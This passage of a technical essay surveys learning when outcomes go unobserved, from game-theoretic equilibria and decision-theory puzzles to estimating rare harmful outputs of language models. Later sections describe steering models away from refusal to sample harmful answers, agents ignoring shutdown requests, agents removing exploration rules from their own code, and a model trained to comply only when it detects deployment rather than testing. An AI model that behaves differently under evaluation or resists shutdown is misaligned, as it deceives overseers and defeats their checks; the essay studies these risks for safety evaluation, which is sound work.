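Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is the best one given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). The beliefs can still be wrong about how others would reply to moves that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about those replies.

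The example is a self-confirming equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. If the agent discounts each round by a factor $\gamma$, switching to cooperation gives it a higher return when $3\gamma^2 > 1$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.58. But a partner that never cooperates would produce exactly the same record, and defecting would then be the right choice.

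With other kinds of feedback, the agent could tell the two partners apart. For example, if it could watch its partner play against others, it might see the partner reward two cooperative moves in a row. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends the concept of self-confirming equilibrium to players who doubt their own models, and proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer self-confirming outcomes.

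### Two cooperative moves in a row

Random exploration is a slow way to learn the value of repeated cooperation. If the agent cooperates at random in 1 percent of rounds, it makes about 100 cooperative moves in 10,000 rounds. Nearly all of them are isolated, so they earn 0 instead of 1 and make cooperation look bad. The agent cooperates twice in a row only about once in 10,000 pairs of rounds.

Even then, when the partner cooperates in the third round, the agent has a 99 percent chance of defecting and earning 5. If it credits each reward to the move it made in the same round, it will wrongly treat that 5 as more evidence for defecting. It earns the 3 from mutual cooperation only if it randomly cooperates three times in a row, which happens about once in a million tries.

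An agent that remembers its last two moves, and credits them with later rewards, can escape mutual defection in stages. It first learns that two cooperative moves lead to a 5, so it starts making them on purpose, and can then discover that a third leads to lasting cooperation. A planned trial of three cooperative moves is much quicker. It earns $0 + 0 + 3$, the same total as three defections, and against a partner that never cooperates it earns only 3 points less than defecting.

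### How exploration can widen the path to cooperation

In other games, randomness in single moves helps a great deal. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes games in which the players' actions also change the environment. In one of them, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. If either player defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers. It has a 5 percent chance of recovering each round.

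Both players learn with an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the ratio between a player's probabilities of cooperating and defecting, and let $D$ be the current difference in value between the two actions. With time in suitable units, learning follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \eta z.$$

The bonus makes past differences in value lose their influence on $z$ over a time of about $1/\eta$, so a player keeps a strong preference for defecting only if defecting stays much better than cooperating. Without the bonus, every past difference keeps its influence.

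With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\eta = 0.5$, cooperation emerges from only about half of the possible starting policies. With $\eta = 1.5$, it emerges from every starting policy that gives both actions some probability. Larger bonuses can undermine cooperation because they also weaken the preference for cooperating.

Solving the equations for two identical players shows why. If both cooperate less than about 48 percent of the time, defecting has the higher value, so they defect more and more. With $\eta = 0.5$, this decline stops when they cooperate about 13 percent of the time. With $\eta = 1.5$, the bonus is strong enough to bring them back above 48 percent, and cooperation then rises to nearly 100 percent. With $\eta = 5.5$, cooperation settles at about 51 percent.

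However, Geng and colleagues assume that value estimates adjust much faster than policies, so each player in this model has an accurate estimate of what cooperating would earn against the current partner, even if it rarely cooperates. The bonus therefore helps by weakening old preferences, not by filling gaps in the data. Geng and colleagues also warn that more randomness in single actions may not produce the coordinated sequences that complex tasks require. The partner that waits for two cooperative moves is a small example.

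Differences between learners can have a similar effect. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents. Each agent cooperated with probability $p$ after the other player cooperated and $q$ after the other player defected. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$, each extra unit of cooperation brings back $b(p-q)$, using the other player's $p$ and $q$. Cooperating therefore increases a player's payoff when the other player's $p - q$ is greater than $c/b$, which was 0.5 in the main simulations.

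When all the agents learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it settled on a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of defections. The slow learners kept rewarding cooperation long enough for the others to gain by cooperating. The agents are given the exact effect of a small change in strategy on their payoff, so this study also doesn't address the problem of missing outcomes.

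### Patience, and mistakes that survive it

A patient agent has more reason to try unfamiliar actions, because it can use what it learns for longer. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) study large populations whose members meet new opponents each period and see only what happens in their own matches. They prove that, as these agents become more patient and live longer, their behavior approaches a Nash equilibrium. Earlier proofs needed lifetimes to grow faster than patience, but this one allows the two to grow at any relative rates.

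The first part of the argument compares an optimal learner with a simple one that tries every action $m$ times and then sticks with the one that did best. Over a horizon of $H$ periods, the trials reduce the average reward per period by about $m/H$, and choosing the wrong action afterwards reduces it by about $1/\sqrt m$. With $m = H^{2/3}$, both losses are about $H^{-1/3}$, which shrinks to zero as $H$ grows. The optimal learner must do at least as well on average, given its beliefs. Most of the proof then shows that it also does well in each possible true environment.

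An example with two roads shows what happens when commuters are impatient. Route B always takes half an hour. Route A takes either an hour or no time, and the chance that it takes an hour equals the share of commuters on it. New commuters expect this chance to be about 75 percent. If their discount factor is below 1/3, they never try A, even though it is empty and would take no time.

As commuters become very patient, half of them end up on A. But the chance of a delay there is then 50 percent, so both routes take half an hour on average, the same as when everyone used B. The first commuter to try A would have found it clear, but that would have been little evidence of how long the trip would take if many people used it. The average trip would be shortest, at about 26 minutes, with a quarter of commuters on A. A suitable toll on A would lead patient commuters to that split.

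The theorem also requires, roughly, that the agents' initial beliefs give enough weight to every possibility and do not tie an opponent's behavior in one situation too closely to that opponent's behavior in another. Fudenberg and He construct a game in which two players' beliefs violate the second condition. Each can take a safe payoff of 0.4 or make a move that would reveal how a third player behaves. Each expects the other to reveal this soon, and what they see in the meantime makes them more pessimistic about making the move themselves. Both keep taking the safe payoff forever, however patient they are, although either would earn 0.5 on average by making the move.

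Patience also does less to correct some mistakes than others. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and rational learning*, illustrate this with the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got their house, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relied on the false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. This raises the question of why lawmakers wouldn't use a simpler false belief, such as that lightning strikes criminals.

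In their model, the belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last. Patient young people would commit a few crimes, find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and keep committing crimes. But to discover the truth about the river, someone has to make false accusations, and accusers only get the chance after a crime. If crimes are rare, an accuser who experiments may wait a long time to use what they learn, so even a patient accuser doesn't experiment.

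*Superstition and Rational Learning* places the first mistake one step off the path of play and the second two steps off. It defines a *subgame-confirmed equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium in which play after any single deviation is self-confirming. In certain simple games, where each player moves at most once, patient learning can lead to the outcome of such an equilibrium, so false beliefs two steps off the path can last.

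Reaching cooperation with a forgiving partner in the prisoner's dilemma also takes two departures from the agent's usual play. But the agent controls both moves and can plan them together, whereas an accuser has to wait for somebody else to commit a crime. The theorem doesn't cover repeated games like this one, in which each player moves many times.

Even mistakes one step off the path can last if the learners start with unusual beliefs. According to Fudenberg and He, an example in *Rational Learning One Step off the Path* (Li and Pan, 2026) uses learners who are certain that an opponent behaves the same way at two decision points. Play can then stay at a Nash equilibrium whose outcome no subgame-confirmed equilibrium produces, however patient or long-lived the learners are.

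### When others respond to the policy itself

In the examples so far, other players react to the agent's past moves. Other players may also react to the agent's disposition, because they have read about it, dealt with similar agents or inspected its code. The best-known case is *Newcomb's problem*. An agent can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

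Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, turn this into a learning problem with smaller rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box, now worth 10, with probability $p$, and the other box is always worth 5. Taking one box then earns $10p$ on average, taking both earns $10p + 5$, and the value of the policy is

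$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

The best policy is therefore always to take one box. But an agent that compares the two actions always finds that taking both is worth 5 more:

| Policy | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes 99% of the time | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |
| Takes one box 99% of the time | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |

Philosophers call a decision *ratifiable* if, once the agent has made it, no other act looks better. Bell and colleagues apply the idea to policies. Let $q_\pi(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ when the others are responding to policy $\pi$. The policy is *strongly ratifiable* if

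$$\pi(a) > 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; q_\pi(a) = \max_b q_\pi(b),$$

so every action it ever takes must be a best action given the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes qualifies.

Their main theorem covers learners that estimate the value of each action, such as Q-learning and Sarsa. Suppose such a learner increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates become accurate. If its policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. Otherwise some other action would be better, the estimate for that action would eventually become the highest, and the learner would switch to it. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that explores enough can therefore converge only to the policy worth 5, even though another policy is worth 10.

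A learner that stops exploring needs accurate value estimates only for the actions it keeps taking. Bell and colleagues show that its final policy must then be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the actions it still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including the policy of always taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent in that problem can be better off because it never tries taking the second box.

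Exploration can also fail to correct a bad policy. In another example, two players earn 2 each if both choose $a$, 1 each if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. The other player follows the same policy as the agent but draws its action separately. If the policy chooses $b$ 99 percent of the time, $b$ earns 0.99 on average and $a$ earns 0.02. Occasionally trying $a$ therefore makes it look almost worthless, although a policy that always chose $a$ would earn 2.

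Sometimes the learner never settles on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where the agent is more likely to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each of the two cities with equal probability. An agent that takes its favorite action except for rare random trials can't do that, so its favorite keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which a softmax learner that starts near the only ratifiable policy tends to move away from it.

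Accidental deviations can mislead in either direction. Bell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving looks good, with fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips. If the car always drove carefully and people knew it, they might cut in front of it more often. Trips would then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit would disappear.

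Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing for the research institute MIRI, give the example of an employer who wants to hire a security guard who won't steal. The employer is a very good judge of character, or can read the guard's source code. A single random theft might benefit the guard, because the employer could not have predicted it and might not punish a one-off, but a guard with a settled habit of stealing would lose the job.

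The same applies to an agent that software halts after 1 percent of shutdown requests. The trials measure how well stopping works while everyone expects the agent to continue. If people knew that it always stopped, they might request shutdown sooner or for smaller problems, and the average score for stopping could change. To learn the value of always stopping, an operator would have to run that policy long enough for people to adjust to it.

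### An agent that predicts its own choice

An agent can also predict its own behavior. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action $A$ with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it, $E(U \mid A)$. If the agent is certain that it won't take some action $B$, then $P(B) = 0$ and the calculation for $B$ divides zero by zero. Averaging an action's outcomes in a log with no examples of it fails in the same way, but the agent's zero probability is part of its own beliefs and can determine what it does.

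Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, notes that a perfectly rational agent always has this problem, because it has no chance of taking the worse option. One answer is that real agents sometimes slip, but Pruss doubts that anyone choosing between a donut and a year of torture has any chance of picking the torture. Moreover, Good's theorem, which implies that more information leads to better decisions, is about perfectly rational agents and is false of imperfect ones.

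Even if an agent sometimes takes an action by accident, the value it learns for that action may not be sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will almost certainly take a bad action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. That possibility gives the best action a defined expected utility, but the utility includes the harm from the damage, so the agent may rate the bad action higher.

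The *five-and-ten problem* shows how a bad choice can support itself. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant describe, the agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it proves that taking the five earns more than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

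Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets 0." The agent ends up taking the five, as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the five.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
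3. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this as well.
4. By *Löb's theorem*, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So $P$ does have a proof.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find this proof. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first would take the ten in this simple world, but it could still fail in worlds that are harder to predict. Demski and Garrabrant use this example to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of what "would happen" if an agent acted differently. They don't expect the failure to be a major practical problem for intelligent machines.

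*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same trap without proofs of this kind. It uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and works like a betting market. Suppose a rich trader bets that taking the five would earn 5 dollars and taking the ten would earn less. The agent believes the market and takes the five. The first bet is correct, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

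This is a worst case, because one trader starts with most of the money. A commenter on the post also points out that some logical inductors could avoid the trap by using proofs. The example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions would lead to.

### Forced exploration and its failures

The usual remedy is to have the agent take every action with a small probability. The trader's bet against the ten then counts whenever the agent takes the ten, and the trader loses, so the agent learns to take the ten nearly all the time. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one.

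Exploration can be disastrous when mistakes are permanent, and it can also mislead the agent when the outcome depends on the whole policy. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an action may have different results when the agent chooses it than when the exploration rule forces it. Suppose the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so a random choice doesn't change the prediction. Taking the ten therefore looks better in every trial, and the agent settles on it and misses the larger reward, much like the learner in Newcomb's problem.

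In a problem called *Troll Bridge*, staying on one side of a bridge is worth 0.5 and crossing it is worth 1. But if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that starts out pessimistic about crossing does it only when the rule forces it to, so it gets 0 each time and never learns that crossing by choice would be safe.

*Musings on Exploration* considers this test unfair because the troll punishes the random trials that make it possible to learn about causes. It argues that one could design a similar troll for most methods of exploration, and perhaps even for people who try something just to see what happens.

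The post's own objections to forced exploration are more practical. Exploration can lead to irreversible mistakes, and estimates for rare actions are unreliable because dividing by a small probability magnifies any error, as in inverse propensity weighting. The post instead proposes that an agent explore only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the downsides, and ask a human when an action might be irreversible. It also predicts that capable agents would remove a forced exploration rule from their own code.

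One reader of the post objected that an agent would keep the rule if it recognized that it needed the rule to reason about alternatives. Another argued that a logical inductor learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, so a large agent facing a choice only once could simulate a smaller one and see what happened when the smaller one took the ten. The post's author answered that the standard version still keeps exploring forever.

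### Conditional oracles

Another approach uses the possibility of a slip without making the agent slip. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* starts from the observation that the habit of taking the five is extremely unstable. If the agent takes the ten with probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$E[U \mid \text{ten}] = \frac{10\,\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = 10$$

for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small. The expression is undefined only at exactly zero, so it makes sense to use its limit, 10.

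The post makes this precise with a *conditional oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about the probability of one program's output given another's. The programs can use the oracle too, so the agent can ask about its own choice. When an action has zero probability, an ordinary oracle of this type could give any answer. The post therefore considers random mixtures that give every oracle some probability, so that every action has some probability too. It allows only answers that are limits of the answers in such mixtures, or averages of those limits.

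The post proves that a consistent oracle of this kind always exists, and that an agent using it always takes the ten. It compares the idea to *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* in game theory, which requires each player's strategy to remain a best reply when the others make rare mistakes, called trembles. The trembles exist only in the mathematics, so the agent never has to take a dangerous action to learn its consequences.

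When there are more than two actions, the post splits the decision into a chain of two-way choices, such as "take the first bill or move on." The first choice can sometimes be wrong because the agent expects to choose badly later, as a correction to the post acknowledges. The post leaves open whether the method works with logical inductors, what happens when several agents using it meet, and whether something like Troll Bridge would make it fail.

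Conditional oracles also solve a narrower problem than an agent faces when it learns from experience. The oracle answers questions about a program that fully describes the situation, including what each bill is worth. If the agent didn't know what the ten-dollar bill was worth and had never taken one, the limit would still define an expected value for taking the bill, but that value would come entirely from the agent's prior beliefs.

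## How likely an action is when no record contains it

A conditional oracle works for any action whose probability, called its propensity, is above zero, but the size of the propensity matters for a system in use. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests will give about a thousand in a billion requests, but probably none in a test of 3,000. Even a log that never contains the action puts an upper limit on the action's propensity.

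### The rule of three

If an action has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the upper 95 percent limit on $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 trials without the action, the limit is about 0.1 percent, which still allows a million occurrences in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one in a billion, a tester would need three billion trials without an occurrence. In the shutdown example, the agent continued after all 2,000 requests, so the limit on its chance of stopping is about 0.15 percent. Testers can count behavior that does occur, such as the ignored shutdown requests in ShutdownMod.

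The trials have to be independent, and in tests of language models they often aren't. Suppose a tester writes 30 prompts, samples 100 answers to each, and sees nothing dangerous. For those 30 prompts, the average chance of a dangerous answer is below 0.1 percent. But the tester has tried only 30 prompts, so as many as 10 percent of the prompts users might write could produce a dangerous answer every time.

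### Token probabilities and decoding settings

Anyone with access to a language model's token probabilities can calculate how likely a reply is without sampling replies and counting how often it appears. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a reply of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of about one in a million.

Most actions can be expressed by many different replies. An agent could agree to stop by writing "Stopping now", "I have halted the task" or thousands of other sentences, and the probability of stopping is the sum of their probabilities. If 10,000 wordings each had a probability of one in a billion, the agent would stop about once in 100,000 requests. Nobody can list every wording, so the probability of any one of them is only a lower limit on the probability of stopping.

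The sum also depends on the decoding settings, which determine how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most likely token, so for each prompt, every reply but one has a probability of exactly zero. *Top-p* sampling discards the least likely tokens, for example those outside the top 95 percent of the probability, so any reply that needs a discarded token also has a probability of exactly zero.

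These zeros disappear when somebody changes the sampling settings. Suppose an agent's first token decides whether it stops, and stopping has a probability of 0.1 percent at the standard temperature of 1. The agent would never stop with greedy decoding or a top-p setting of 95 percent. Without those settings, it would stop on about one in a million requests at a temperature of 0.5, and on about 3 percent of requests at a temperature of 2.

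Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a single greedy answer can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks for getting around refusals. For each request they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1, and a separate model judged which answers were harmful.

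| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even a very accurate judge could produce figures like these by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate is lower, because wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 50,000 would be enough to produce the full 17.9 percent. If the judge is about as accurate with the other models, most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen is real.

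### Sampling from a less safe model

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still misses anything much rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. To make this version, they add a *steering vector* to the model's internal activations, which pushes it away from refusing. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ to request $x$, $q(y\mid x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

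$$\hat P(\text{harmful}\mid x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

This is inverse propensity weighting again, except that the analyst chooses the logging policy. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful ones about 95 percent of the time. A sample of 500 from the altered model would contain about 250 harmful answers with an average weight of 1/5,000, giving an estimate of about one in 10,000.

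Positivity is required here too, so the altered model must be able to give every harmful answer the original can give. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's, or by letting the altered model write only the first few tokens. They also have to choose how strongly to steer, because stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but these may be unlike those the original would give, in which case a few answers get most of the weight.

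The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it hardly tests the method on probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some estimates are much lower than that, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is too low for ordinary sampling to confirm. If the altered model seldom gives the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may show no sign of the problem.

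Each of these estimates applies only to the exact wording of one request. The team had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 percent with the worst rewording. So to predict what happens in use, a developer also has to know which requests people will send.

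### Forecasting the worst request

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats requests as draws from a distribution. Each request has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior being studied. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of requests is likely to include some with even higher ones. The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities found in a small test to forecast the highest in a large deployment.

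Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a few possible shapes for the tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for a transformed version of the probabilities. This implies that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

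with positive constants $C$ and $k$, which they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so the formula multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in requests. The highest elicitation probability would then be about 0.2 percent among 10,000 requests, about 1.7 percent among 100,000, and about 6.5 percent among a million. The formula thus predicts a risk of bad answers in larger sets of requests, although the 1,000 test requests would probably not have produced any.

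The team generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence.

On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. 72 percent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the worst request in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

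In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues allowed for different wordings by looking for a keyword anywhere in the answer. They sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts were still off by 0.17 on average.

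Another experiment is closer to the shutdown example. The model answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down, under 100,000 different system prompts (the instructions a developer puts before a conversation). When no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. A multiple-choice answer may differ from what an agent does in the middle of a task.

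All these forecasts assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals would break this assumption. The experiments also extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but in one of their applications the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

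Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover all wordings of an answer. Using 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted how likely the other 70 percent were to include a very risky one. This test was fairly easy because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every original request on both sides, so the held-out requests would not have been new in substance.

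Real traffic is the most direct source of representative requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses a uniform sample of past traffic to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. Its estimates were better than those from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, partly because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 had similar rates in many categories. The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. The rule of three again limits what a uniform sample can show about very rare behavior.

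### Reaching rare events in stages

*Multilevel splitting* works without an altered model by dividing one rare event into several more common ones. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model writes answers above some extreme length. The tester sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The tester then makes small random changes to those prompts to produce a new set of 1,000, accepting only changes that keep the answers at least as long as the shortest of the 100. The tester keeps the top tenth of this second set and produces a third set in the same way. If 300 prompts in the third set produce answers above the target length, the estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.003$.

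Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach with models accessible only through prompts and answers. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 generated at least 20,000 tokens for an estimated 1.3 percent of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high setting, did so for an estimated 0.03 percent or so. That estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced only about one such answer on average. In the four cases where the team could compare the method with ordinary sampling, the average estimates agreed.

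Such an estimate depends heavily on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of another language model, and the strings need not make sense. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the prompts they sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Taking the vocabulary from a different model changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5 percent with its own vocabulary and 0.93 percent with that of a small Qwen model. They present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in use.

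Estimators can also disagree when the distribution is fixed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several estimators on a benchmark with known answers. The inputs are random sequences of independent tokens, the models have one to four layers, and decoding is greedy. The task is to estimate how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token, for tokens where this happens with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The benchmark includes these probabilities, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

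The methods failed in different ways:

- Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, and returned zero.
- A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations, as if they were independent, gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.
- A new form of multilevel splitting, which searches over activations instead of text, was closer to the truth on average but had more scattered errors.

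The new method performed best or nearly best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimates did better. A developer might prefer that method for a catastrophic behavior, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. One weakness of the new method is that an activation it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type. It is also unclear whether these results hold for large models and realistic prompts.

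### Systems that behave differently in tests

Even a perfect estimator gives a probability only for the situations it samples. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems whose behavior depends on cues that they are being tested, such as the wording of a system prompt. The paper's theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The testers observe behavior in only a finite set of situations.
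2. A system's policy can depend on cues that are correlated with testing.
3. Two possible policies behave identically in all the tested situations but differently in others.

Each test result is then equally likely under both policies, so no test of behavior in those situations can show which one a system follows. This parallels the argument about two worlds with the same log, but concerns behavior instead of outcomes.

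The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If every conceivable policy counts as possible, the assumption is trivially true, and a calculator that has passed a million tests could still get the next sum wrong. For a real system, we want to know how plausible the second policy is given how developers trained the system, which the theorem doesn't address. Santos-Grueiro therefore calls the result conditional and accepts that tests can reveal failures and measure how well a system behaves in the situations they cover.

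The proof doesn't need the cues either, because any difference in untested situations is enough. Cues matter when the tests are a random sample of ordinary use. A system that couldn't recognize a test would then misbehave as often in tests as elsewhere, so the rule of three would put an upper limit on how often it misbehaves. That limit wouldn't hold for a system that recognizes tests, because it could misbehave only outside them.

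Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how large the difference can be. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in ordinary use. Let $I$ be the amount of information, in natural units, that the system's input carries about whether it is in a test, when tests and ordinary use are equally likely. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

For example, if a system's best guess about whether it is in a test is right 55 percent of the time, $I$ is about 0.005 and $V$ is at most 0.10. An action that never occurs in tests could still occur in up to 10 percent of ordinary use. To keep that figure below 0.1 percent, the best guess would have to be right no more than 50.05 percent of the time. The bound therefore helps little with rare, dangerous actions unless the tests are almost indistinguishable from ordinary use.

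A simulation illustrates the problem. Agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails surround the grid's bridge in every test but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the cautious agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the other failed 0.008 percent. In ordinary use, the rates were 0.024 and 48.4 percent. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few test grids would have noticed the difference at once, but the tester would have had to think of varying the guardrails.

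Santos-Grueiro then trained a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to behave this way. It learned to output a refusal label when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and a compliance label when it indicated deployment. It chose the intended label for every new request when the system prompts were exactly those used in training, but only 15.9 percent of the time when they were reworded. With the reworded prompts, two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, and all but one of the 960 valid labels were refusals.

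The experiment shows that a model can learn to switch between policies, but this model learned to because its training data contained the switch, so the result isn't evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The reworded prompts also show that a learned cue can be very narrow. Testers who didn't know the exact deployment wording would have seen the model comply only once in 1,440 attempts.

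### Predicting an agent from what it wants

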